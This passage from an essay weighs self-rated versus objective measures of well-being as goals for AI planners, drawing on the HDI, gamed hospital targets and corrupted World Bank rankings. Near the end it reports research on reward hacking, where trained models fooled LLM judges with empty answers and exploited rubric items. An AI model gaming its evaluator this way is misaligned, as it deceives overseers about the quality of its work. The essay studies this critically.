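The patient studies are a reason not to go much further and overrule contented people in general. To many outsiders, a paralysed person who says life is good seems to have learned to expect little. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but fully conscious. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. The happier members may have been more likely to reply, but an official would need some evidence besides their paralysis to assume that all 47 were deceiving themselves. In Singur, the widows' deprivation gave Sen independent grounds to doubt their answers about their health, which is a question of fact. A paralysed person has much more authority on whether their own life is happy.

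### Correcting mistakes without appointing a judge

People also misjudge possible futures because they have their facts wrong. Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river.

Harsanyi built a correction of this kind into preference autonomy. He argued that we should count a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. Philosophers call preferences corrected in this way idealised. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy and malice.

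To make these corrections, someone has to decide which facts are relevant, what counts as careful reasoning and which preferences are antisocial. This brings back the judge whom Hibbard wanted to avoid. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a deeper problem. To compare two very different lives fairly, a person might have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one of them could change how the other looks. There may be no single, fully informed version of Ann whose verdict would settle the matter.

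Some corrections require much less judgement than others. Telling a man that the bridge is unsafe only requires knowing about the bridge, whereas working out what he would want if he were wiser requires a view about wisdom. Hibbard's visualisation requires relatively little judgement because it shows Ann what a future would contain and leaves her values alone. The AI's designers still decide how the future looks and how long she can explore it, but they have much less room to substitute their own values than someone who rewrites her preferences.

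### Ratings that express concern for others

The altruistic ratings that Hibbard allows are hard to read as measures of the rater's own well-being. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that may be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers much later, but Parfit never hears of it. It's hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better.

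Altruistic ratings can also count some people's interests more than once. Suppose an AI can raise Pia's rating by 0.3 or Lou's by 0.4. If everyone rates only their own life, it helps Lou. But suppose Pia has three friends who would each rate the future in which she gets help 0.1 higher for her sake, and Lou has no friends. The total gain from helping Pia is now 0.6, so the AI helps her instead.

The obvious remedy is to ask a narrower question, such as "how good would this future be for you?" That would protect Lou, though people might find it hard to answer without thinking of their children or friends. It would also leave no one to speak for those who give no ratings, such as animals, future generations and people who refuse to let the AI model them. An AI could ask both questions and keep the answers separate, using the narrow ones to measure well-being and the broad ones to learn what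 people think is right. Hibbard asks only one question and uses the answers for both purposes. This makes his formula simpler, but its result is better described as an average of what people want for the world than of how well their lives would go.

### Can a number hold a person's values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are too thin to represent what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another, without giving the reason. It might be a tendency to choose the option, a liking for it or a considered judgement in its favour. Concepts such as health, beauty and honesty are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values like these, so an AI that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new situations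 in ways people would endorse.

Suppose Ann rates a future with a new motorway at 0.3. She might dislike the noise, or she might object to the demolition of a neighbour's house. If the next plan is a quiet railway that requires the same demolition, the AI can't tell from her rating of the motorway what she will think of the railway.

Hibbard's system would ask the model of Ann about the railway separately, and the model would have learned from years of her conversations, which presumably include many of her reasons. This answers part of the objection, because her reasons can shape each rating even though they don't appear in it. But the AI then adds up the ratings, and nobody who sees the total can tell whether Ann objected to the noise or to an injustice.

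A second objection concerns values that people cannot weigh against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. Philosophers test for this by imagining a small sum of money added to one option. If the options were exactly equal, the money should settle the choice, but many people would be just as torn as before.

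Hibbard anticipates the objection that numbers can't capture human nature, and answers that utility functions can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. But the migrant's preferences are not complete, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. If Hibbard's AI asked the migrant to rate both countries, it might get 0.50 and 0.51 and treat the second as better. One remedy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention is to let a utility be an interval. The migrant could then answer "between 0.3 and 0.7" for both countries, and the AI could identify the choice as hard and leave it to the person. This would keep self-assessment and drop only the requirement for a single number.

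Their larger proposal differs more from Hibbard's. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to each system's social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate those standards. These standards are rules that someone has to interpret, so Hibbard's worry about ambiguity applies. But people have a say in writing them, and in a negotiation they can argue about reasons, which they can't do with ratings.

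### What developers tell their models

Companies that run AI assistants already write standards of this kind, and must decide what a model should do when a user wants something that looks bad for them. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

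*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage on paternalism. OpenAI wants neither a model that aims only for immediate approval nor one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

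OpenAI thus lets its models use idealised preferences as a reason to speak up, but forbids them to act on those preferences without asking the user. Hibbard's AI routinely acts on predicted judgements. The difference can be justified because an assistant can ask its user about the email, while a planner comparing billions of futures can't ask everyone about each of them. But when only a few options are left and the stakes are high, a planner could ask real people too, and OpenAI's rule is a good reason to make it do so.

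In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, OpenAI also explained why it treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, the company wrote, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level." This concern is close to Hibbard's objection to judges, since OpenAI would be acting as one.

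OpenAI hasn't given up that position entirely, since it writes the Model Spec and limits how developers and users can direct the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in the difficult cases, where a user's wishes and interests conflict.

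Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a larger role to a view of what is good for people. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It treats flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, and honesty and support for real human connection and personal growth as signs of care. This resembles a short objective list, although Anthropic presents it as accumulated human wisdom about how to be good for someone, not as a theory of well-being.

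The same document describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Whether a user's reliance on Claude is a problem depends largely on whether they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

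## Why are objective measures ambiguous?

Hibbard objects that rules written in words are ambiguous, so somebody has to decide the doubtful cases. The same objection applies to a statistical index such as the Human Development Index (HDI). Its formula is fixed, but somebody had to choose which parts of life to count, which records to use for them, how much weight to give each and how to combine them. None of these choices follows from the records, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite decisions.

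### Brunei, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the HDI since 1990. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026) describes it as a summary of a country's average achievement in health, knowledge and material well-being. UNDP converts each of these into a number between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product:

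- health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)
- education = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (mean years of schooling / 15)
- income = ln(income per person / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100)
- HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Expected years are the years of schooling a child starting school now can expect to receive, and mean years are the average that adults have completed. Income is in dollars, adjusted for price differences, and taking the logarithm (ln) makes each doubling of income count equally. UNDP chose all the limits, including the $75,000 above which extra income is not counted.

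The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020 (UNDP, *Human Development Report 2026*). Iceland ranks first, Norway second and South Sudan last (Zachrisen, *Global utvikling i krabbegir*, 2026). China has reached 0.813 and joined the "very high" group (Shen, *China enters very high human development group*, 2026). The group starts at 0.800, another limit that UNDP chose.

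The HDI leaves out inequality, sustainability and how people feel about their lives, though UNDP also publishes versions that include some of these. Iceland's HDI for 2023 was 0.972, but its score is 0.923 in UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex I HDI Table* (2025), which adjusts for inequality. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex PHDI Table* (2025) adjusts instead for carbon emissions and material use, which lowers Iceland's score to 0.735 and its rank by 40 places. Norway falls 49 places. Whether emissions belong in the index depends on its purpose. They mostly harm people elsewhere or in the future, so they make little sense in a measure of how well Icelanders are living now, though they make good sense in a planner's overall goal.

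The HDI weights health, education and income equally. The table below compares three countries with almost the same score to show how much this choice of weights matters. The first five rows come from UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025). The last three give the index recalculated with half the weight on one dimension and a quarter on each of the others.

| | Brunei | Kazakhstan | Costa Rica |
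|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 75.3 | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| Expected years of schooling | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Mean years of schooling | 9.3 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Income per person | $75,827 | $30,989 | $23,417 |
| Published HDI | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Half the weight on health | 0.84 | 0.84 | **0.86** |
| Half the weight on education | 0.80 | **0.83** | 0.81 |
| Half the weight on income | **0.88** | 0.84 | 0.83 |

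Each country ranks first under one set of weights. Someone who thinks long lives matter most would rather see a country develop like Costa Rica, and no further statistics about the three countries would show that person to be wrong.

### What is a year of life worth?

Until 2010, UNDP combined the three scores with an arithmetic mean. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 then got 0.7, the same as a country with 0.7 in all three. UNDP switched to the geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score in another. The first country now gets 0.62.

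The switch can reverse an AI planner's decision. Suppose a country has an average income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60 years. The planner can afford either clinics that would add a year to life expectancy or a road that would raise average income by $70.

- The clinics raise the health score from 0.615 to 0.631, which is 0.015 or 2.5 per cent.
- The road raises the income score from 0.348 to 0.358, which is 0.010 or 2.9 per cent.

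A planner using an arithmetic mean would build the clinics, because that mean rises more with the larger absolute gain, while a planner using a geometric mean would build the road, because it rises more with the larger percentage gain. An extra year of life in this country is worth about $107 of annual income per person with the arithmetic mean and about $59 with the geometric mean. In Costa Rica, it is worth about $2,500 and $2,200, respectively.

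In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) warned that most users would not realise how much less weight the new index put on long life in poor countries. According to his VoxEU article *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the index valued an extra year of life at 51 cents in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country it covered. A policy that cut life expectancy there by a year and raised average income by 52 cents would have counted as human development. Ravallion calculated that the change of mean had lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), he put the value at the other extreme, in Qatar, at $8,800.

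The Zimbabwean figure is so low because Zimbabwe's average income, $176 a year, was only slightly above the $163 that UNDP then used as the bottom of its income scale. The country's income score was therefore close to zero, and another 52 cents raised it by almost 4 per cent, about the same percentage by which losing a year of life lowered the health score. UNDP has since lowered the bottom of the scale to $100.

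Ravallion's prices look lower than they are because people would receive the extra income every year. In the country with the clinics and the road, $59 a year over 60 years comes to about $3,500, or three and a half years' income. That is not an absurd price for one more year of life. But Zimbabwe's life expectancy was about 47, so 51 cents a year came to only $24 over a lifetime, or seven weeks' income. His criticism is therefore convincing for Zimbabwe but much weaker for countries well above the floor.

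In the debate with UNDP, a defender of the new index thought its trade-offs were irrelevant, yet agreed that it had been a mistake to fix them at a constant rate in the old index. Ravallion replied that choosing which mean to use is itself a choice about trade-offs. People who use the HDI only as a rough picture of the world can reasonably ignore its implied trade-offs, but an AI that maximised the HDI would have to apply them when choosing between the clinics and the road.

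### Indicators that point both ways

Suppose a company opens a counselling service, and sickness absence rises over the following year. Work there may have become more stressful, or people who used to come in while ill may now feel able to take time off. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) include sickness absence among their indicators of physical well-being, but warn that both it and the use of support services may reflect either worse conditions or better access to help. The divorce rate is another of their indicators, and a low rate may mean either that marriages are happy or that unhappy spouses can't afford to leave.

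A researcher could interview the company's staff to find out why absence had risen. An AI instructed to lower the absence figure would have no reason to ask, and might lower it by making sick leave harder to get.

Ruan and colleagues want to reduce this problem by pairing surveys with administrative records. They cover six dimensions of what they call flourishing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. To measure financial well-being, for example, a firm might ask workers how secure they feel and also look at their wages, debts and savings. Surveys are well tested, but Ruan and colleagues consider them too slow and expensive on their own to keep up with the spread of AI through workplaces.

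They then combine the dimensions into a total, F, and define the Return on Flourishing of a project as the change in F divided by the resources spent on it. They also propose putting F into an AI's objective:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is what the AI would otherwise maximise, such as profit or output, and α and β are weights. Ruan and colleagues suggest that β should approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal.

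Somebody has to choose the formula's weights, which set how much each person counts, how much each dimension counts and how far the AI may trade flourishing for profit. Suppose a new tool raises workers' financial well-being by 0.10, lowers their relational well-being by 0.06 and changes nothing else. F goes up if all six dimensions have equal weight, but down if relationships count twice as much as money.

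The effect of the weights also depends on the units. If Π is profit in dollars and F runs from 0 to 1, then with α at 0.001 and β at 1, a million dollars of profit would add 1,000 to R, while flourishing could add at most 1.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the weights and that their measure is not ready to serve as an AI's reward. As safeguards, they propose that a firm should normally expand an AI project only if the total gain is positive, no dimension falls below an agreed threshold and no group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights, and the project should do at least as well as the alternatives.

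In a hypothetical example from Ruan and colleagues, an AI system raises a company's output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning in their work. By ordinary business measures, the system would be a success. Ruan and colleagues' rules would require the company to redesign it, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers a say in how it operates. These rules would prevent some bad trade-offs, but people still have to decide where to set a threshold and which losses are unacceptable. Ruan and colleagues leave those decisions to public and stakeholder deliberation.

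IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from a professional association of engineers, does not use a single total score. Havrda and Rakova (2020) describe the process in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*. Developers work with users and other affected people to identify how a system might change their well-being. They then draw up a dashboard of objective and subjective indicators, collect the data, improve the system and repeat.

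Havrda and Rakova imagine a company building an assistant that suggests games and reading for parents and children. It could help disadvantaged families, but it might also reduce the time parents spend with their children. A dashboard could show both effects, but the company would still have to decide whether more reading made up for less time together.

### A model as the judge

A judged measure avoids some of these difficulties because a judge can consider the circumstances. A good judge would ask why sickness absence had risen before calling it bad. But judges need to know roughly what to look for, and whoever instructs them has to make many of the same choices as the designer of an index.

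*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) uses language models as judges. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark tests how well a model's answers support seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69 per cent of its 1,229 questions, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism, have a fixed right answer. The others ask for advice, for example on whether to pay off debt or save.

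A judge model, taking the role of an expert in the relevant dimension, answers 25 yes-or-no questions about each piece of advice. Each "yes" adds or subtracts points. For example, advice gets 5 points if it fits at least three-quarters of the dimension's principles and 1 point if it strengthens social connections, but loses 100 points if it promotes harmful behaviour. The total is then rescaled to between 0 and 100, with negative totals set to 0.

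Judges for the other dimensions also score the advice if they consider it relevant to theirs, so a suggestion to discuss retirement savings with one's family may earn a score for relationships. The score for a dimension is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of fixed questions answered correctly, the average score for advice in that dimension, and the average score for relevant advice from other dimensions. The final score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

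OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models with 72, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. The average was 60. No model reached Hilliard and colleagues' target of 90, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Models did best on finances, averaging 81, and worst on faith, averaging 35. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the scores still show which of the designers' choices mattered.

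Using a geometric mean made little difference to o3, whose seven scores have an ordinary average of 73. Including faith made more difference, since o3 would have scored 78 without it. The Harvard framework behind the benchmark treats religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh dimension, drawing on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Many religious people would find a measure of flourishing without faith badly incomplete, while many others would be puzzled to see a model lose marks over faith.

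The two tests of character also gave very different results. On average, models answered 32 per cent of the fixed questions correctly, but the judges gave their advice 87 out of 100. GPT-4o mini scored 6 per cent on the fixed questions and 85 out of 100 for its advice. Each fixed question has four choices, so guessing would have produced about 25 per cent, and a score of 6 per cent suggests that the model had trouble with the format. Even so, the gap between the results is a reason to doubt that both tests measure the same thing.

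Some items in the judges' questionnaire are also debatable. A reply can earn one point for exhorting the reader "in alignment with clear values" and another for strongly encouraging decisions in line with the dimension. But Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats moralising as disrespectful, so a judge following it might mark down a reply that earns these points.

The benchmark scores advice but doesn't measure whether people who follow it flourish. Hilliard and colleagues say that measuring this would take a long-term study.

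### How much do judges disagree?

Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare their judges with human experts but have not yet done so. They defend the method by citing research in which a model judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This support is weaker than it sounds, because a judge can achieve that result by always picking the majority's answer, even if the minority is right. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer and 30 per cent prefer another, two people picked at random will agree 58 per cent of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with a random person 70 per cent of the time.

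*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared judges on the narrower question of sycophancy, which is unjustified agreement with or praise of a user. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview rated 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek V3, a model from a different company, provided ratings for 582 comparisons. The two judges had a weighted agreement of 93.3 per cent, but the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.70. This can happen when most scores are low, because two judges that give nearly everything a 1 or a 2 will seem to agree even if they differ on which responses are worst.

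Five people also rated 73 of the responses, chosen because Gemini's repeated votes on them had varied. Gemini agreed closely with their combined verdict, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the five agreed with each other much less. Combining their ratings hid these differences, which would have affected an AI that relied on any one of them. This is weak evidence about people in general, because Keough was one of the five and three were family members.

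In Keough's study, Gemini scored each response for sycophancy and recorded whether it refused or carried out the user's request. Refusal or compliance explained only 29 per cent of the variation in the sycophancy scores. Many prompts asked for nothing harmful, so there was nothing to refuse. Responses to demands for praise had an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for responses to requests for help with unethical acts. Someone who defined harm as complying with bad requests would have missed most of the flattery, however reliable the judge was.

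None of the judges in these comparisons were asked how well a person's life was going. The medical studies come closer to that question, and they found that emergency staff and spinal cord patients viewed the patients' lives very differently.

### Settling the choices in public

Defenders of objective measures can accept all this and reply that people can state the choices openly and argue about them. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes the weights it uses to compare better health with higher incomes, so donors who disagree can dispute specific weights. GiveWell says that the weights come from its staff's personal values. It also compares its approach with that of governments, whose estimates often imply that a year of healthy life is roughly two to three times as valuable as doubling someone's income for a year.

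Ravallion (2011) asked UNDP for the same openness. He wrote that if its staff believed economic growth was the overwhelming issue for Zimbabwe, they should argue for that explicitly instead of letting it follow from how they combined the parts of an index.

This reply answers the charge that an objective measure must hide its value judgements, but it is weaker against Hibbard, because somebody still has to interpret the measure in conditions its designers never foresaw. If children with AI tutors learned more in eight years of school than earlier children had learned in twelve, their education score in the HDI would fall, because it counts years of schooling, and someone would have to decide whether to change the formula. Publicly chosen weights also draw on people's own views of what matters, so an index that uses them is not entirely an alternative to asking people.

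Designers can also test whether the disputed choices affect the decision. If the clinics added five years of life expectancy instead of one, they would score higher than the road under either mean, and designers wouldn't need to decide which mean is better. An AI could run such tests on thousands of plans and act only on the clear cases. When the answer depends on the weights, as it does for Brunei, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica, the test can't show which weights are right, but the AI can at least refer the choice to people.

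Keeping the indicators separate, as IEEE 7010 does, prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. This approach works well for a team that meets to discuss a product. But an AI that must choose by itself needs some way to rank a plan that offers more health and less schooling against one that offers less health and more schooling, and any such ranking again trades one indicator against the other.

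Another reply is that self-ratings are ambiguous too. If an AI asks Ann how good a future would be for her, she might think of her health, her children or whether she would be proud of her life. Hibbard's own two formulas use ratings of different things, the first of a person's recent experience and the second of a whole future world. Answers to a narrow question can also leave out a great deal. Ruan and colleagues point out that someone's loneliness score may stay the same while they spend fewer hours with loved ones, have fewer people to call when ill and grow less close to their remaining friends.

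This objection is right that designers still make judgements when they ask people, because they have to write the question. People also use rating scales differently, which is another problem. But while the HDI applies one formula to everyone, Ann can give her health as much weight as it has in her own life once she has understood the question, and her neighbour can give it less.

The drawback of this flexibility is that we can't tell from her rating how she weighed things, whereas Ravallion could work out how much UNDP's formula valued a year of life in Zimbabwe because UNDP had published it.

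## How are objective measures corrupted?

Publishing an index's formula shows outsiders how its components are weighted, but it doesn't protect the data. People who supply the records can falsify them. People whose work the index covers can raise its value without serving its purpose. If the measure depends on someone's judgement, that person may take bribes or have a stake in the result. Hibbard names corruption as a danger of objective measures without giving examples, though many exist.

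### False records

Until 2021 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, published *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of most of the world's countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. The ranking didn't measure well-being, but Bank staff produced it like a rule-based index, by collecting facts about each country, such as how long it took to comply with tax rules, and turning them into a score.

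*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports the findings of lawyers the World Bank hired to investigate suspicious changes to the data. In October 2017, the finished version of *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about China's ranking for months. Aides to the Bank's president had staff test the effect of adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai didn't work, because applying the same method to other countries would have raised China's rivals too.

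Staff then searched for entries they could change with some justification and without disturbing other countries' scores. For instance, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans, so staff gave China more credit for it. With two other changes, this raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back in 78th place. Machen and colleagues attribute the changes to pressure from the president's aides and from Georgieva. She told Devex that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). The World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the ranking the day after the lawyers submitted their report.

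Ambiguity and corruption worked together here. Because the law had two plausible readings, staff could pass off a political favour as a technical correction.

Governments can also falsify figures before any international body sees them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported economic growth with the growth in their night-time lights, as recorded by satellites. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A true rate of 2 per cent would therefore be reported as 2.7 per cent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52 per cent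 over the 21 years from 1992 to 2013 would seem to have grown by 75 per cent. If the same error affected income per person, it would add about 0.02 to the country's income score in the HDI, roughly twice what the road in the earlier example added.

The method is indirect and doesn't prove that any particular government lied. Light might track growth differently in autocracies for innocent reasons, although Martinez found that differences in economic structure and level of development didn't explain the gap. The pattern in the figures also suggests manipulation. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022), Martinez says that the inflated numbers are concentrated in public investment and government spending, which nobody outside the government can confirm. Autocracies don't seem to inflate trade figures, which others can check.

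### Waiting times in England

A measure can also be corrupted when most of the records are accurate. From 2001, England's Department of Health published yearly star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based on about 50 targets. Managers whose organisations did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet economic planning.

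One target required hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share of patients who spent longer than that in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Some of this improvement was real, but Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff during the weeks when waiting times were measured. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

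At one large hospital, the eye department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Economists and psychologists had predicted this. The economist Charles Goodhart studied the British government's failed attempt to control inflation through money supply targets. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply, saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. Campbell's law thus adds to Goodhart's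 that the activity itself may get worse, as it did in the eye department.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose a hospital manager is considering four changes:

| Change | Rise in share of patients seen within four hours (percentage points) | Benefit to patients (in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an evening doctor | 2 | 2 |
| Hire two more nurses | 4 | 4 |
| Open another treatment room | 6 | 5 |
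| Keep patients waiting in ambulances | 12 | −5 |

Among the first three changes, the one that raises the figure most is also the best for patients. A manager under little pressure may never think of the fourth, or may reject it as absurd, so the figure works well as a guide. A manager who must raise the figure by ten points to keep their job can do so only with the fourth change, which is the only one that harms patients. Strong pressure favours the options that raise the figure most, and these are often the ones where a higher figure no longer reflects an improvement in what it is meant to measure.

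England may still have been better off with the targets. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' time in emergency departments by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14 per cent, even though it also led doctors to admit more patients and treat them more intensively. The relative effect on deaths was smaller over a full year. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

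Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. In March 2003, 10 per cent of patients on the list for planned hospital treatment in Scotland had been waiting over a year, as had 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, compared with almost nobody in England, according to the official figures. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* argues that managers are unlikely to take a measure seriously if they have no reason to game it, so designers should expect gaming and plan for it. This is a reasonable conclusion for a health service, but the ratings could easily have done more harm than good if the harmful shortcuts had been more common, and nobody audited the figures systematically enough to know how common they were.

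It is still hard to tell real progress from gaming. English hospitals now remove people from waiting lists after checking whether they still need treatment. Parallel Parliament's *Surgery* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer that the health service pays hospitals £33 for each entry they close above a certain level. Many closures are proper, since some patients have had treatment elsewhere or no longer want it. But the national figures don't show why someone left the list if no completed care was reported. The Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025) puts these unreported removals at about 245,000 a month, while the list shrank by about 30,000 between April and May 2025. The list would not have shrunk if hospitals had made an eighth fewer of these removals.

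NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) reports that unreported removals made up 17 per cent of all removals before the pandemic and have averaged 14 per cent since 2021. This is good evidence against a new surge of improper removals, but it doesn't show how many removals were proper in either period.

### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave auditors a reason to please their clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many auditors reported readings just below the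 limit.

Objective measures can be corrupted without bribery, because an auditor who reports the truth may lose the customer. The World Bank had a similar conflict of interest in the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*. A senior official wanted a country other than Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. After a check confirmed that Jordan's data were correct, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the ranking covered, and first place would have made the advice look effective.

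A company that built an AI planner and also supplied the model that judged its results would have much the same conflict of interest as a plant with its own auditor. Even if the company sincerely wanted unbiased judgments, it could be slower to fix errors that made its planner look good.

### What a more powerful optimiser finds

A hospital manager compares a few plans, whereas an AI may compare thousands. Suppose one plan in 1,000 raises an indicator without helping anyone, and always scores higher than the plans that do help. A manager who considers ten random plans has a 1 per cent chance of coming across such a plan. An AI that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find at least one, and will choose it.

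Testing the indicator might not reveal the problem. If developers checked it on 100 random plans, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none was a trick, in which case the indicator would look excellent. Ruan and colleagues make the related point that AI scales up whatever objective its designers give it, so small errors in the objective can have large effects.

Managers also understand the purpose of a target. Bevan and Hood note that some health workers report their own failures even when this is against their own interests. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. A system trained only to raise a score gets no reward for reporting its own failures.

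Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect of stronger optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models to get high scores from a reward model, a model that learns to rate answers, and used a second, larger reward model as a stand-in for what people wanted. As training went on, the first reward model's scores kept rising, while the second's rose at first and then fell. The experiment is artificial because both sets of scores came from models, but this let the researchers see exactly where the scores diverged.

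Developers have since run into this problem when training models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a model that was being trained to solve problems, with another model marking its answers. It ended up writing short, empty openings instead of solutions, because the judge often marked them as correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports a similar problem with rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. The model quickly learned to exploit particular items, and its scores rose without its answers really improving.

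In both cases the researchers noticed the trick and changed the judge or the rubric to penalise it, but this only helps with tricks that somebody has noticed. Empty answers are easy to recognise, whereas a judge of well-being might reward answers that seem much more plausible. A model trained to maximise its score on the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which rewards advice that strengthens social connections, might learn to end every reply by suggesting that the user call a friend. It could take years to find out whether this advice helped anyone.

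### Who handles the ratings?

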